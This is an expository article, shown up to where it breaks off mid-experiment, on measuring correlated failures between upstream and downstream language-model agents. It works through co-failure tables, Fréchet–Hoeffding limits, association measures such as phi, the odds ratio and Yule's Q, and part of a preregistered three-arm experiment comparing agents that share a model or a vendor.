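# Correlated failures between upstream and downstream language-model agents, and how to measure them

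## Two agents in a chain and the joint record of their failures

A language-model agent is a large language model wrapped in software that lets it take actions such as calling tools, reading files, keeping notes and sending messages. Organisations have begun to connect several agents so that one agent's output becomes the next one's input. Correlated failure is the tendency of such agents to fail on the same tasks more often than their separate error rates would predict. It matters because people usually estimate a whole system's reliability from the scores of its parts. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide for organisations from Australia's Gradient Institute, warn that agents that are each safe alone are not necessarily safe together.

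The smallest case has two agents. The upstream agent passes its output to the downstream agent, which works from it.

### An invoice, two agents and a mark for each

*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) describes a test environment in which agents work out the value-added tax (VAT) on cross-border invoices. One version uses two agents. The upstream agent sorts each line item into a category of goods or services and determines which country's tax rules apply. The downstream agent uses those decisions to look up the rate, check for exemptions and decide whether the supplier charges the tax or the customer accounts for it. A rule engine, which is ordinary code with no language model, computes the right answer to every step, so each agent can be scored separately.

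In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) give each agent a written contract and count a failure whenever code finds that the agent has broken at least one of the contract's hard clauses. They avoid using a language model as judge, which matters for measuring correlated failures because a judge that misread the same tasks for both agents would record joint failures that never happened. When the evaluation reaches no verdict on an action, they leave it out of the count, since calling it a pass or a fail would bias the rates.

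Suppose the upstream agent picks the wrong country and the downstream agent then looks up that country's rate correctly. Santos marks every step against the right answer for the invoice, so the downstream agent fails unless the two countries happen to share a rate. Someone could instead mark the downstream agent on what it did with the input it got, and then it would pass. Both rules are defensible, but the first records an inherited error as a joint failure, while the second leaves it out. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) treats the labelling of steps as a modelling decision for much the same reason, and shows that changing the convention can make a dependence problem seem to disappear.

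### The co-failure table

An agent's failure rate is the share of tasks on which it fails, whatever the other agent does. Co-failure means that both agents fail on the same task. Suppose the office runs 1,000 invoices through the chain and writes down both marks for each one. The counts (invented here, to keep the arithmetic easy) form a co-failure table:

| | Downstream fails | Downstream succeeds | All invoices |
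|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream fails | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Upstream succeeds | 150 | 650 | 800 |
| All invoices | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The totals along the edges, called the margins, give failure rates of 20% upstream and 30% downstream. The four inner cells hold the joint record.

Two agents' failures are independent if learning that one agent failed on a task would not change the probability that the other did. The probability of co-failure is then the product of the two failure rates, called the independence product. Here that is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 60 invoices, but the table shows that both agents failed on 150.

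Nobody could have found the 150 by testing the agents separately. A benchmark score is a margin, and two margins leave one number free inside the table: once the co-failure cell is known the other three follow by subtraction, but until then many tables fit. The failure rates do set limits. Call them a and b. The agents cannot fail together more often than either of them fails at all, so co-failure is at most the smaller of a and b. And the share of tasks on which at least one agent fails is a + b minus the co-failure rate, which cannot exceed 1, so co-failure is at least a + b − 1, or zero if that is negative. Statisticians call these the Fréchet–Hoeffding limits:

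max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(a, b)

For the two VAT agents, the limits are 0 and 0.2. With the same pair of scores, they could have anywhere from 0 to 200 joint failures, and between 500 and 700 invoices could come out entirely right. The lower limit is above zero only when the two failure rates add up to more than 100%. For example, agents with failure rates of 70% and 60% must fail together on at least 30% of tasks.

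Lin and colleagues illustrate the same gap with two steps that each succeed half the time, depending on a coin flip. If both succeed on heads, the pair succeeds half the time. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the pair never succeeds. Multiplying the two rates incorrectly gives a quarter in both cases.

Separate tests may also give the wrong marginal failure rates. People tend to test a downstream agent on clean inputs, but in the chain it receives the upstream agent's output, mistakes included, and its failure rate there can be quite different.

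### Multiplying along the chain

Engineers nevertheless usually estimate a chain's reliability by multiplying its agents' success rates, a rule known in reliability engineering as Lusser's law. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly gives an example in which every agent succeeds 98% of the time. Three agents in sequence then succeed 94.1% of the time, five 90.4%, and ten 81.7%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same formula to single steps. At 99% success per step, a run of 69 steps is more likely than not to contain an error.

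The product is correct only if each agent's task is an independent trial, and the O'Reilly article states this assumption. A few paragraphs later, however, the article warns that once an agent introduces a wrong assumption, every agent after it works from the corrupted state. If that is true, as it may well be, the trials are not independent, and the article's table of percentages does not apply to the system described in the warning. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* offers the formula only as a baseline, because agents sometimes recover from errors and because dependence can move the true figure well above or below it.

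Some designers make a weaker assumption, that the agents are linked only by the output one hands to the other. In an earlier version of their framework, Bhardwaj and colleagues required that once the handoff meets its specification, the downstream agent's success does not depend on what happened inside the upstream agent. They say that version stated the condition but never tested it. In *Can Dependencies Induced by LLM-Agent Workflows Be Trusted?*, Yao, Song and colleagues (2025) describe a similar assumption in systems that split a goal into subtasks, and argue that it often fails to hold during execution because the system has no access to the right answers while it runs.

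The rate at which both agents succeed always equals the upstream agent's success rate multiplied by the downstream agent's success rate *on the tasks where the upstream agent succeeded*. In the VAT table, this gives the true figure, 0.8 × 650/800 = 0.65. The ordinary product uses the downstream agent's overall success rate, 0.7, instead and gives 0.56. A clean-input test generally measures neither of these downstream success rates. It includes invoices on which the upstream agent would have failed, and those may be harder.

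### One covariance, two opposite errors

The size and direction of the mistake come from a short calculation. Let A equal 1 when the upstream agent fails and 0 otherwise, and let B do the same for the downstream agent. The covariance of A and B, call it c, is the average of A × B minus the product of their averages. Since A × B equals 1 only when both agents fail, this gives

P(both fail) = ab + c

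The chance that both succeed is 1 − a − b + P(both fail). Substituting the first line, and noting that 1 − a − b + ab factors, gives

P(both succeed) = (1 − a)(1 − b) + c

The same c appears in both lines with the same sign. It is positive when the agents fail together more often than independence predicts, negative when they fail together less often. (Analysts often rescale this association into a correlation or an odds ratio, but the raw covariance is what moves the two probabilities.)

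In the first arrangement, as in the VAT chain, both agents must succeed. The covariance of their failures is 0.15 − 0.06 = 0.09. Multiplying the agents' success rates gives 56% of invoices correct, but the actual figure is 65%. The product is too low because the failures are positively dependent. With each agent's failure rate fixed, fewer invoices are spoiled in total when the failures fall on the same invoices (350 in the table, against 440 under independence).

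If the downstream agent instead redoes the whole determination as a backup, the office needs at least one of the two answers to be right and some way to tell which. With the same table, multiplying the two error rates gives an expected 6% of invoices on which both answers are wrong. Both are wrong on 15%, two and a half times as many. In this case positive dependence makes the product too low, so the second agent provides much less protection than the calculation implied.

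The two errors are the same size in percentage points, but the second matters far more in practice, and increasingly so as agents improve. Suppose two agents each succeed 98% of the time, as in the O'Reilly example. If both must succeed, multiplying their success rates gives 96.04%, and the true rate must lie between 96% and 98% however their failures depend on each other. Few people would redesign a system over a difference that small. If one agent backs up the other, multiplying their failure rates gives a joint failure rate of 0.04%, but the true rate could be as high as 2%, fifty times the estimate.

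*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) multiplies error probabilities in the backup arrangement. It assumes that if one run of a model errs with probability p, two runs with different random seeds both err with probability p². The paper justifies this by citing the seeds and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, though it later relaxes the assumption. Different seeds make the random draws independent, but any information missing from the model is missing in both runs.

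*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models a checker that catches a fraction q of true errors when its own weaknesses are unrelated to them. If the checker shares the cause of an error with probability ρ, and always misses the errors whose cause it shares, the fraction it catches falls to q(1 − ρ). In the VAT example, the upstream agent errs on 20% of invoices. If the checker's weaknesses are unrelated to those errors, it catches 80% of them, and 4% of invoices go through with an error. If half of the errors have a shared cause, it catches only 40%, and 12% of invoices go through with an error.

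Measured dependence between agents' failures can be very large. In one part of their experiment, Bhardwaj and colleagues ran two copies of the same model, mistral-small-24b, as a two-agent chain on 6,000 tasks. The upstream agent failed on 39.4% of them and the downstream agent on 37.2%. If these failures were independent, both agents would have failed on 14.6% of the tasks and both would have succeeded on about 38%. In fact, both failed on 36.3%, almost the highest rate possible given their individual failure rates, and both succeeded on 59.7%. But when Lin and colleagues measured dependence between successive steps in chained question answering, they found a small positive correlation in one of four conditions.

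Published claims do not all agree on whether positively correlated errors make an error-free run more or less likely. An appendix to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which proposes reliability measures for agents on long tasks, argues that they push the chance of such a run *below* the product of the steps' success rates. The appendix is right that positive correlation increases the variance of the number of failed steps, but it does not follow that clean runs become rarer. With fixed failure rates, a larger variance means that some runs collect many failures and, for two steps, it necessarily means that more runs have none. The coin example refutes the appendix's bound, since two steps that succeed or fail together on a fair coin are both right half the time, while the formula caps that chance at about 29%.

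Long chains may still do much worse than a product of benchmark scores predicts. The more likely explanation is that the scores are too high for the conditions inside the chain. Lin and colleagues make a related point about the confidence that agents report for each step. They argue that positive dependence cannot by itself explain a large overestimate of reliability, so the confidence figures need a separate check.

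The two agents' failures can also be negatively dependent. Santos expects a chain to succeed more often than the product of the agents' separate success rates when errors cluster on the same hard cases, and less often when errors are spread across different cases or arise at the handoff. For example, the upstream agent might classify an invoice correctly but pass on a record that omits a detail the downstream agent needs. This adds downstream failures on invoices where the upstream agent succeeded, which lowers the covariance.

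### Three ways to fail together

Positive dependence needs an explanation, and there are three main candidates.

The first is propagation, in which an upstream error causes a downstream error through the text handed over. Reid and colleagues give an invented but plausible case. A forecasting agent at a manufacturer misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as 105K. The purchasing agent accepts the figure without question and orders materials for 105,000 units, and the agents after it rearrange the factory and book the trucks. The purchasing agent's arithmetic was correct, and it would presumably have ordered the right amount if the forecast had been right.

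Two agents' failures can be correlated even without any contact between the agents, because some tasks are hard for most models and both agents will tend to fail on those and succeed on the rest. Suppose half of the invoices are simple and half are hard. The upstream agent fails on 5% of the simple ones and 35% of the hard ones, the downstream agent fails on 10% and 50%, and within each group their failures are independent. The overall failure rates are 20% and 30%, as before, but the agents now fail together on 9% of invoices instead of 6%, only because the two groups are pooled. This is also why fresh random seeds do not justify p². Two runs can be independent on every task and still be dependent across a set of tasks that vary in difficulty.

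The third candidate is shared weakness, where both agents fail on tasks that other models of similar ability can do. Reid and colleagues imagine five fraud-detection agents, all fine-tuned from one base model. Fraudsters find a phrasing that the base model reliably misclassifies, so all five agents miss it, and their agreement looks like confidence. Using different base models helps less if they were trained on much the same text. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) adds that agents on different models typically also share a prompt template and a source of evidence. Shared prompts and evidence fit the scheme less neatly. A wrong document in a shared database can mislead any model that reads it, so within that system the task looks difficult, but it becomes easy once someone corrects the document.

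A single co-failure table cannot tell these apart. Each of the following stories produces the VAT table exactly, taking expected counts:

- All 1,000 invoices are equally hard. The upstream agent errs on 200 of them by chance. The downstream agent fails on 75% of the invoices where it receives an error and on 18.75% of the others.
- The upstream agent's errors never affect the downstream agent, but 250 invoices are hard for every model. The upstream agent fails on 80% of those and on none of the rest; the downstream agent fails on 75% of those and 15% of the rest.
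- The numbers are the same as in the second story, but the 250 invoices turn on a tax rule that these two agents both have wrong and that comparable models get right.

The three stories call for different repairs. Checking the handoff would help only in the first. Replacing one of the agents with a comparable model should help in the third but not in the second. The four counts are the same in all three, and collecting a million invoices instead of a thousand would only estimate the same proportions more precisely.

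Separating the causes requires information from outside the table, such as how other models do on the same invoices, or what the downstream agent does when it receives a corrected handoff. Even then, the causes can combine within one task. The upstream agent gets a hard invoice wrong, and its answer then misleads a downstream agent that might have got the invoice right. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* raises this problem for observational studies of agent errors in general. Errors are not assigned at random, so task difficulty may explain part of any association between an early mistake and a later one. Bhardwaj and colleagues accept the same limit on their study of a two-agent chain. They think propagation may well have added to the co-failure, but they do not claim to have measured how much.

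## Measures of association and the question each one answers

Adding the covariance to the product of two agents' failure rates gives the rate at which both fail, but the covariance is a poor way to compare pairs of agents because its largest possible value depends on how often the agents fail. Statisticians have proposed many alternatives, which can rank two pairs differently by strength of association even when computed from the same counts.

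Two invented pairs of agents each run on 1,000 tasks. The upstream agent fails on 100 tasks in both pairs. The downstream agent fails on 100 tasks in the equal pair and 294 in the unequal pair.

| | Both fail | Upstream only | Downstream only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pair | 80 | 20 | 20 | 880 |
| Unequal pair | 98 | 2 | 196 | 704 |

The four counts, in that order, are n₁₁, n₁₀, n₀₁ and n₀₀. As before, a and b are the upstream and downstream failure rates and c is the covariance. The downstream agent's failure rate is d₁ on tasks where the upstream agent failed and d₀ on the others.

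| Measure | Formula | Range | Equal pair | Unequal pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream failure rate given upstream failure | d₁ = n₁₁ / (n₁₁ + n₁₀) | 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Risk difference | d₁ − d₀ | −1 to 1 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Relative risk | d₁ / d₀ | 0 to ∞ | 36 | 4.5 |
| Jaccard overlap | n₁₁ / (n₁₁ + n₁₀ + n₀₁) | 0 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Phi | c / √(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)) | −1 to 1 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
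| Binary Kendall's tau-a | 2c | −½ to ½ | 0.140 | 0.137 |
| Odds ratio (OR) | n₁₁n₀₀ / (n₁₀n₀₁) | 0 to ∞ | 176 | 176 |
| Log odds ratio | ln OR | −∞ to ∞ | 5.17 | 5.17 |
| Yule's Q | (OR − 1) / (OR + 1) | −1 to 1 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Yule's Y | (√OR − 1) / (√OR + 1) | −1 to 1 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

If two agents fail independently, the two ratios equal 1, and the differences, phi, tau-a, the log odds ratio, Q and Y equal 0. The conditional failure rate and the Jaccard overlap have no fixed value under independence, so neither can show by itself that the agents' failures are associated.

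### Measures that depend on which agent comes first

The measures in the top three rows of the table are directional, meaning they describe what the downstream agent does given what the upstream agent did. An operator who has just found a bad handoff wants the conditional failure rate d₁. But d₁ needs a comparison, because a downstream agent that failed 98% of the time regardless of the handoff would also have a d₁ of 0.98. The statistician Udny Yule made this point in his textbook *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics*, where he warned that the rate of one disability among people with another means little without its rate in the population.

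The risk difference and the relative risk both compare the downstream agent's failure rate after an upstream failure with its rate after an upstream success. These rates are 80% and 2.2% in the equal pair, and 98% and 21.8% in the unequal pair. The risk differences are therefore similar, at 78 and 76 percentage points, but the relative risks are 36 and 4.5. The relative risks differ mostly because of the baseline, which is the failure rate after an upstream success. No failure rate can exceed 100%, so with a baseline of 21.8% the relative risk cannot go above 4.6, however strongly the agents' failures are linked.

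Swapping the agents changes the conditional probability and the relative risk. In the unequal pair, the upstream agent also failed on only a third of the tasks that the downstream agent failed, and the relative risk in this direction is about 118. Someone tracing bad final answers back to their source would want the one-third figure.

### Measures that treat the agents alike

The remaining measures give the same value whichever agent comes first. The Jaccard overlap is the share of tasks with at least one failure on which both agents failed. It leaves out the tasks that neither agent failed, so adding a thousand trivial tasks to the test set does not change it. (Like everything in the table it works from pass-or-fail marks, so it does not distinguish two agents that gave the same wrong answer from two that went wrong in different ways.)

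Bhardwaj and colleagues describe the Jaccard overlap as the fraction of observed failures that a redundant agent fails to catch. This description can make a backup look more protective than it is. In the unequal pair, the second agent would rescue only 2 of the first agent's 100 failures, but the overlap is just 0.33 because the second agent adds 196 failures of its own. d₁ is the better measure for judging a backup.

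Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to marks of 0 and 1. Its absolute value is the square root of the product of the two risk differences, one taken in each direction. For the unequal pair, these differences are 0.76 and 0.33, so phi is 0.50.

Kendall's tau-a compares the agents' failures on two tasks drawn at random. The pair of tasks is concordant if each agent failed on exactly one task and it was the same one, discordant if each failed on exactly one but on different ones, and tied otherwise. Tau-a is the probability of a concordant pair minus the probability of a discordant one. Hauke and Kossowski, in *Comparison of Values of Pearson's and Spearman's Correlation Coefficients*, count this direct interpretation among the main advantages of Kendall's tau. When failures are rare, almost every pair is tied, so tau-a is small even if the agents fail together nearly every time.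 Tau-a is twice the covariance, which Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, show never exceeds ¼ for two events. Tau-a therefore cannot exceed ½, although Bhardwaj and colleagues mistakenly imply that it can reach 1 if both agents fail on half the tasks.

The odds ratio compares odds instead of probabilities. In the equal pair, the odds of a downstream failure are 80 to 20, or 4, after an upstream failure, and 20 to 880, or 1/44, after an upstream success, so the odds ratio is 176. This is also the number of concordant pairs of tasks for each discordant pair. Yule's Q is the share of concordant pairs minus the share of discordant pairs, excluding ties, which here is 176/177 − 1/177 = 0.989.

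Yule's Y is the phi of a hypothetical table whose rows and columns have been rescaled so that each agent fails on exactly half the tasks, while the odds ratio stays the same. For both of the invented pairs, that table is roughly 465/35/35/465, which gives a Y of 0.86.

### Why the odds ratio survives rescaling

Multiply the upstream-fails row of a co-failure table by r₁ and the other row by r₂, then the downstream-fails column by s₁ and the other column by s₂, with all four factors positive. The new odds ratio is

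(r₁s₁n₁₁ × r₂s₂n₀₀) / (r₁s₂n₁₀ × r₂s₁n₀₁) = n₁₁n₀₀ / (n₁₀n₀₁)

since r₁r₂s₁s₂ appears above and below the line and cancels. Dividing every cell by a new total changes nothing either. The log odds ratio, Q and Y depend only on the odds ratio, so they keep their values too. These are the marginal-free measures. Jaccard, phi and tau-a are marginal-sensitive, meaning that their values or their ranges change with the agents' failure rates. The three directional measures keep their values if someone rescales the rows, but not the columns.

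The two invented pairs have the same odds ratio because rescaling the rows and columns of one table gives the other. Multiplying the equal pair's downstream-fails column by 12.25, its upstream-fails row by 0.1 and its other row by 0.8 gives exactly 98/2/196/704. This corresponds to replacing the downstream agent with one whose odds of failing are 12.25 times as high, both after upstream failures and after upstream successes.

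Yule (1912) argued for this property in *On the Methods of Measuring Association Between Two Attributes*, where he compared smallpox records from Sheffield, Leicester and two London hospitals. He had a two-by-two table of vaccination against recovery for each place, and he wanted to know where the two were most closely associated.

| | Sheffield | Leicester | London hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate, vaccinated minus unvaccinated | 0.448 | 0.110 | 0.358 |
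| Vaccination rate, recovered minus dead | 0.512 | 0.491 | 0.466 |
| Covariance | 0.046 | 0.027 | 0.062 |
| Phi | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Q | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Y | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

The places rank in a different order in each of the top three rows. In Leicester's mild epidemic, 88% of unvaccinated patients recovered, so the difference in recovery rates could not have exceeded 0.12 even if every vaccinated patient had recovered.

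Yule then imagined a hospital that gives a new remedy to a few patients, then to more, and finally to nearly all, while the death rates of treated and untreated patients stay the same. Phi would rise until the hospital was treating half its patients and then fall, though the remedy worked equally well throughout. Yule thought any sensible person would find this puzzling, and he preferred a coefficient that didn't change with the share of patients treated.

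Marking agents' output selectively can also change phi and the Jaccard overlap when the agents themselves haven't changed. Suppose marking is expensive, so a reviewer marks the unequal pair's downstream output on all 100 upstream failures but only on a random tenth of the 900 upstream successes. The expected counts are 98 joint failures, 2 upstream-only failures, 19.6 downstream-only failures and 70.4 joint successes. The odds ratio is still 176, but phi rises from 0.50 to 0.78 and the Jaccard overlap from 0.33 to 0.82.

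### The largest phi that unequal rates allow

Let a be the smaller of the two failure rates. The upper Fréchet–Hoeffding limit on co-failure is then a, so the covariance is at most a − ab = a(1 − b). Putting this into the formula for phi gives

largest phi = a(1 − b) / √(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)) = √( a(1 − b) / (b(1 − a)) )

Phi's maximum equals 1 only when the two failure rates are the same. For the unequal pair it is 0.517, so the observed 0.50 is close to the maximum. If an upstream agent fails on 2% of tasks and a downstream agent on 20%, phi cannot exceed 0.29, even if every upstream failure comes with a downstream one. Jaccard also has a maximum, a/b, which is 0.34 for the unequal pair.

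Judged by the odds ratio, the difference in failure rates accounts for the whole gap between the two pairs in phi and Jaccard. A reader who compared the pairs only by phi or Jaccard would conclude that the equal pair's failures are much more closely linked. Bhardwaj and colleagues found in real data that Jaccard and the log odds ratio gave conflicting results for two of their conditions.

### The dispute over which property matters

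Yule required a coefficient to be zero under independence and to rise with the number of joint cases when the margins are fixed. He did not claim that every measure had to be marginal-free. He called it legitimate for a coefficient to reach 1 either when a single off-diagonal cell is empty, as Q does, or only when both are, as phi does.

Pohle and colleagues are stricter and call a measure proper only if it also reaches 1 exactly when two events coincide as often as their separate probabilities allow. Phi fails this test. For Yule's Leicester table, phi is 0.23 and Q is 0.86. They conclude that phi measures how close two events are to being the same event, not dependence. Phi can still be the right measure for checking whether two agents fail on practically the same tasks, which the unequal pair plainly do not.

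However, their conditions do not determine how to compare pairs with different failure rates. Cole's coefficient, another measure they endorse, divides a positive covariance by its largest possible value. It is 0.78 for the equal pair and 0.97 for the unequal pair, whereas phi is higher for the equal pair and Q is the same for both. Cole's coefficient and Q can both be proper because the condition about stronger dependence applies only to tables with the same margins.

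Geenens (2019) favors the odds ratio in *An essay on copula modelling for discrete random vectors*. Following a 1968 suggestion by the statistician Frederick Mosteller, he treats tables as having the same dependence if rescaling can turn one into another. He also cites an earlier argument by A. W. F. Edwards that any measure of association in a two-by-two table should be a function of the odds ratio. I think this argument is convincing if rescaling correctly describes how a table changes when only the failure rates change.

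But it may not describe what happens when one model replaces another. Suppose the equal pair gets a weaker downstream agent that repeats all the old one's failures and also fails, at random, on 21.6% of the tasks that the old one got right. Its failure rate is 29.4%, the same as in the unequal pair, but the odds ratio falls from 176 to about 18 because the new failures are unrelated to the upstream agent and weaken the association. A "marginal-free" measure is unaffected by only one particular kind of change in the failure rates, and replacing an agent may cause a different kind.

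Karl Pearson, Yule's former mentor, instead assumed that each two-way split came from cutting a continuous, normally distributed variable at some point. He estimated the correlation between the two hidden variables, now called the tetrachoric correlation. Yule objected that some categories have no such gradation, since people who die of smallpox are all equally dead. He had granted in *Notes on the Theory of Association of Attributes in Statistics* that a two-way split need not follow a natural boundary, since sanity and insanity can pass into each other, but he wanted evidence for Pearson's assumption. When he moved the cut in Pearson's own data on the eye colours of fathers and sons, the estimated correlation ranged from 0.28 to 0.58. Pearson and David Heron published a 173-page protest against Yule's coefficient, which the statistician M. G. Kendall, quoted by MacTutor, said missed the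 point throughout.

For agents, the choice depends on how outcomes come to be labeled as failures. A forbidden payment either went through or did not, so there is no hidden scale to recover. If "failure" means a score below 70 out of 100, Pearson's model at least makes sense, and Yule's check is easy to repeat by moving the pass mark to 60 and 80 and seeing whether the estimate changes.

### Where the odds ratio misleads

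The odds ratio's worst practical fault is that people read it as a relative risk. An odds ratio of 176 does not mean that a downstream failure is 176 times as likely after an upstream one. The true figures are 36 and 4.5. CTSpedia's *Odds Ratio*, an entry in an online reference work, gives the general rule that the odds ratio always lies farther from 1 than the ratio of probabilities, unless both equal 1. The exact relation is

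odds ratio = relative risk × (1 − d₀) / (1 − d₁)

The odds ratio is close to the relative risk when downstream failures are rare both overall and after upstream failures. In the equal pair, the downstream agent fails on only 10% of all tasks but on 80% of those where the upstream agent failed, and the odds ratio is almost five times the relative risk. *Factoring a 2 x 2 contingency table* (2019) argues that the odds ratio has no simple interpretation in terms of proportions because of its scaling property. Recovering a risk from the odds ratio also requires d₀.

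The odds ratio is unstable when a cell is small. In the unequal pair, the upstream agent failed alone on only two tasks. If the downstream agent had succeeded on two more of the tasks that the upstream agent failed, the row would be 96 and 4, and the odds ratio would be 86. If it had succeeded on two fewer, the cell would be empty and the odds ratio infinite. Across the same range, the relative risk would vary only from 4.4 to 4.6.

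The usual remedy for an empty cell is the Haldane–Anscombe correction, which adds one-half to all four counts before computing the odds ratio. With 100/0/196/704 this gives a finite value of about 721. Applied to the two original tables, the correction gives 169 for the equal pair and 141 for the unequal one, so the odds ratio is no longer exactly invariant. The correction has little effect in large samples without small cells.

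Q avoids infinite values but crowds strong associations together near 1. Odds ratios of 10, 100 and 1,000 correspond to Q of 0.82, 0.98 and 0.998. All three main conditions in Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiment have a Q above 0.98, though their odds ratios differ by a factor of about seven. Y separates the same three odds ratios somewhat better, with values of 0.52, 0.82 and 0.94. The log odds ratio rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in the odds ratio and is the easiest of these measures to compare across conditions.

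Pooling has a subtler problem. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 tasks are simple and 500 are hard, and the upstream agent fails on 100 of each, so its failure rate doesn't depend on difficulty.

| | Both fail | Upstream only | Downstream only | Neither | Odds ratio | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks | 50 | 50 | 40 | 360 | 9 | 0.4 |
| Hard tasks | 90 | 10 | 200 | 200 | 9 | 0.4 |
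| All tasks | 140 | 60 | 240 | 560 | 5.4 | 0.4 |

The odds ratio is 9 among both simple and hard tasks, but 5.4 when they are pooled. This happens because the odds ratio is non-collapsible, not because of confounding, since the upstream agent fails equally often on both kinds of task. Pooling averages the downstream agent's failure rates, to 70% after an upstream failure and 30% after a success, and the odds computed from an average rate are not the average of the odds. The risk difference stays at 0.4 because averaging the rates also averages the differences between them.

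Because of this, if an analyst adjusts for difficulty and the log odds ratio changes, some of the change may come from the arithmetic rather than from removing a common cause. When difficulty is a true common cause, the two effects can oppose each other, so the odds ratio may barely change even though difficulty explains a good deal of the association. Reporting the risk difference as well helps to separate the two effects.

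### How sure one can be, and how many tasks it takes

Yule gave a standard error for the inverse of the odds ratio: the inverse itself times the square root of the summed reciprocals of the four counts. A small change in a logarithm is a proportional change in the number, so dividing by the inverse gives

standard error of ln OR = √(1/n₁₁ + 1/n₁₀ + 1/n₀₁ + 1/n₀₀)

The standard error of the log odds ratio is 0.34 for the equal pair and 0.72 for the unequal pair. An approximate 95% interval is the log odds ratio plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Converted back to odds ratios, the interval runs from 91 to 341 for the equal pair and from 43 to 720 for the unequal pair. Nearly all of the uncertainty for the unequal pair comes from the cell with two tasks, because its reciprocal, 1/2, is far larger than the other three combined. For the same reason, marking 190 outputs instead of 1,000 in the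 example above raises the standard error only from 0.72 to 0.76.

A bootstrap gives a confidence interval for any of the measures without a formula. The analyst draws 1,000 tasks with replacement from the original 1,000, keeping the two agents' marks for each task together, and recomputes the measure. Bhardwaj and colleagues did this 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results. If many tasks come from the same template, the analyst should draw whole templates with all their tasks, because near-copies of a task are not independent evidence.

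Neither method works when a cell is empty. Yule noted that the standard error of Q is zero when Q is 1, which would mean complete certainty just because one combination of outcomes is missing. The bootstrap has the same problem, because a combination that never occurred in the data cannot appear in a resample. An interval for Q of exactly 1 to 1 is a sign of too few tasks.

Comparing two conditions requires an interval for the difference between them. Checking whether their separate intervals overlap is too strict. If two independent log odds ratios each have a standard error of 0.3, their 95% intervals overlap until the estimates are 1.18 apart, but a difference of 0.83 is significant at the 5% level.

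Rare failures demand large samples. Say that both agents fail on 2% of tasks, and that half of each agent's failures are joint. The four proportions are then 1%, 1%, 1% and 97%, and the odds ratio is 97. Suppose the operator wants to know it to within a factor of two either way. The standard error must be at most ln 2 / 1.96 = 0.354. With n tasks the reciprocals add up to about (100 + 100 + 100 + 1)/n, so

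n ≈ 301 / 0.354² ≈ 2,400

That yields about 24 tasks in each of the three small cells. With only 200 tasks, each of these cells would contain two on average, and there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one was empty. If the failure rates were 0.2% instead, again with half of the failures joint, the operator would need about 24,000 tasks. The estimate depends on the number of failures, so better agents have to be tested on more tasks.

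Detecting dependence takes far fewer tasks than measuring it. If two agents each fail on 2% of 1,000 tasks, the expected number of joint failures under independence is 0.4. Three or more would occur less than 1% of the time, so three joint failures are already good evidence of dependence. Showing that two such agents are close to independent takes many more tasks, because joint failures would make up only 0.04% of them. Establishing that the odds ratio is within a factor of two of 1 would take about 21,000 tasks.

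### Matching the question to the measure

| What the operator wants to know | Measure | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| The upstream agent has failed. How likely is the downstream agent to fail? | Downstream failure rate given upstream failure | Compare it with the rate after upstream success |
| How many extra downstream failures go with 100 upstream failures? | Risk difference × 100 | The extra failures need not be caused by the upstream ones |
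| How many times as likely is a downstream failure after an upstream one? | Relative risk | It has a low ceiling when the downstream agent often fails anyway |
| How many of the first agent's failures would a backup miss? | The backup's failure rate given the first agent's failure | Jaccard can make a poor backup look useful |
| Do the two agents fail on nearly the same tasks? | Jaccard or phi | Neither can reach 1 if the failure rates differ |
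| How far off is the product of the two rates? | Covariance, which is half of tau-a | Its range depends on the failure rates |
| Is the association stronger in this pair than in one with different failure rates? | Log odds ratio, with an interval for the difference | Small cells, and groups of tasks pooled together |
| When each agent fails on exactly one of two tasks, how reliably is it the same one? | Yule's Q | Strong associations all come out close to 1 |
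| What would the correlation be if each agent failed half the time and the odds ratio stayed the same? | Yule's Y | It describes an imaginary table |

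## An 18,000-task experiment on agents that share a model or a vendor

The two copies of mistral-small-24b that failed together on 36.3% of their tasks made up one condition of a larger experiment. Bhardwaj and colleagues kept the upstream agent's model fixed and changed the downstream agent's, to test whether agents fail together more often when they share a model, or at least a vendor. They ran three conditions of 6,000 tasks each.

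### Tasks, models and registered predictions

Six programs generated the tasks. Three covered retail (adding up orders, applying a refund policy, keeping promotions under a cap) and three covered finance (checking transaction limits, screening against a watchlist, including a mandatory disclaimer). Code graded each agent against the hard clauses of its contract.

The upstream agent ran Mistral's mistral-small-24b in every arm. The downstream agent ran a second copy of that model in the same-model arm, Mistral's ministral-8b in the same-vendor arm, and Google's gemma-3-12b-it in the different-vendor arm. The number before the "b" in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. All agents sampled at a low temperature of 0.2 and could write at most 160 tokens, or roughly 120 words.

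The researchers committed their hypotheses, sample sizes and analysis plan to a code repository before generating any results for the three arms. This helps because researchers can easily repeat an agent experiment with another prompt or model until they like the result. They predicted that Kendall's tau-a would be positive in the same-model arm, that it would not rise from same model to same vendor to different vendor, and that both agents would succeed together more often than the product of their success rates. They also listed results that would count against their predictions, such as tau-a failing to fall between the same-model and different-vendor arms. No outside registry holds the plan, so the repository's history is the only evidence of its date, which the researchers acknowledge is a weakness.

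### Three tables and three rankings

| | Both fail | Upstream only | Downstream only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 2,177 | 189 | 52 | 3,582 |
| Same vendor | 2,289 | 66 | 757 | 2,888 |
| Different vendor | 1,987 | 289 | 225 | 3,499 |

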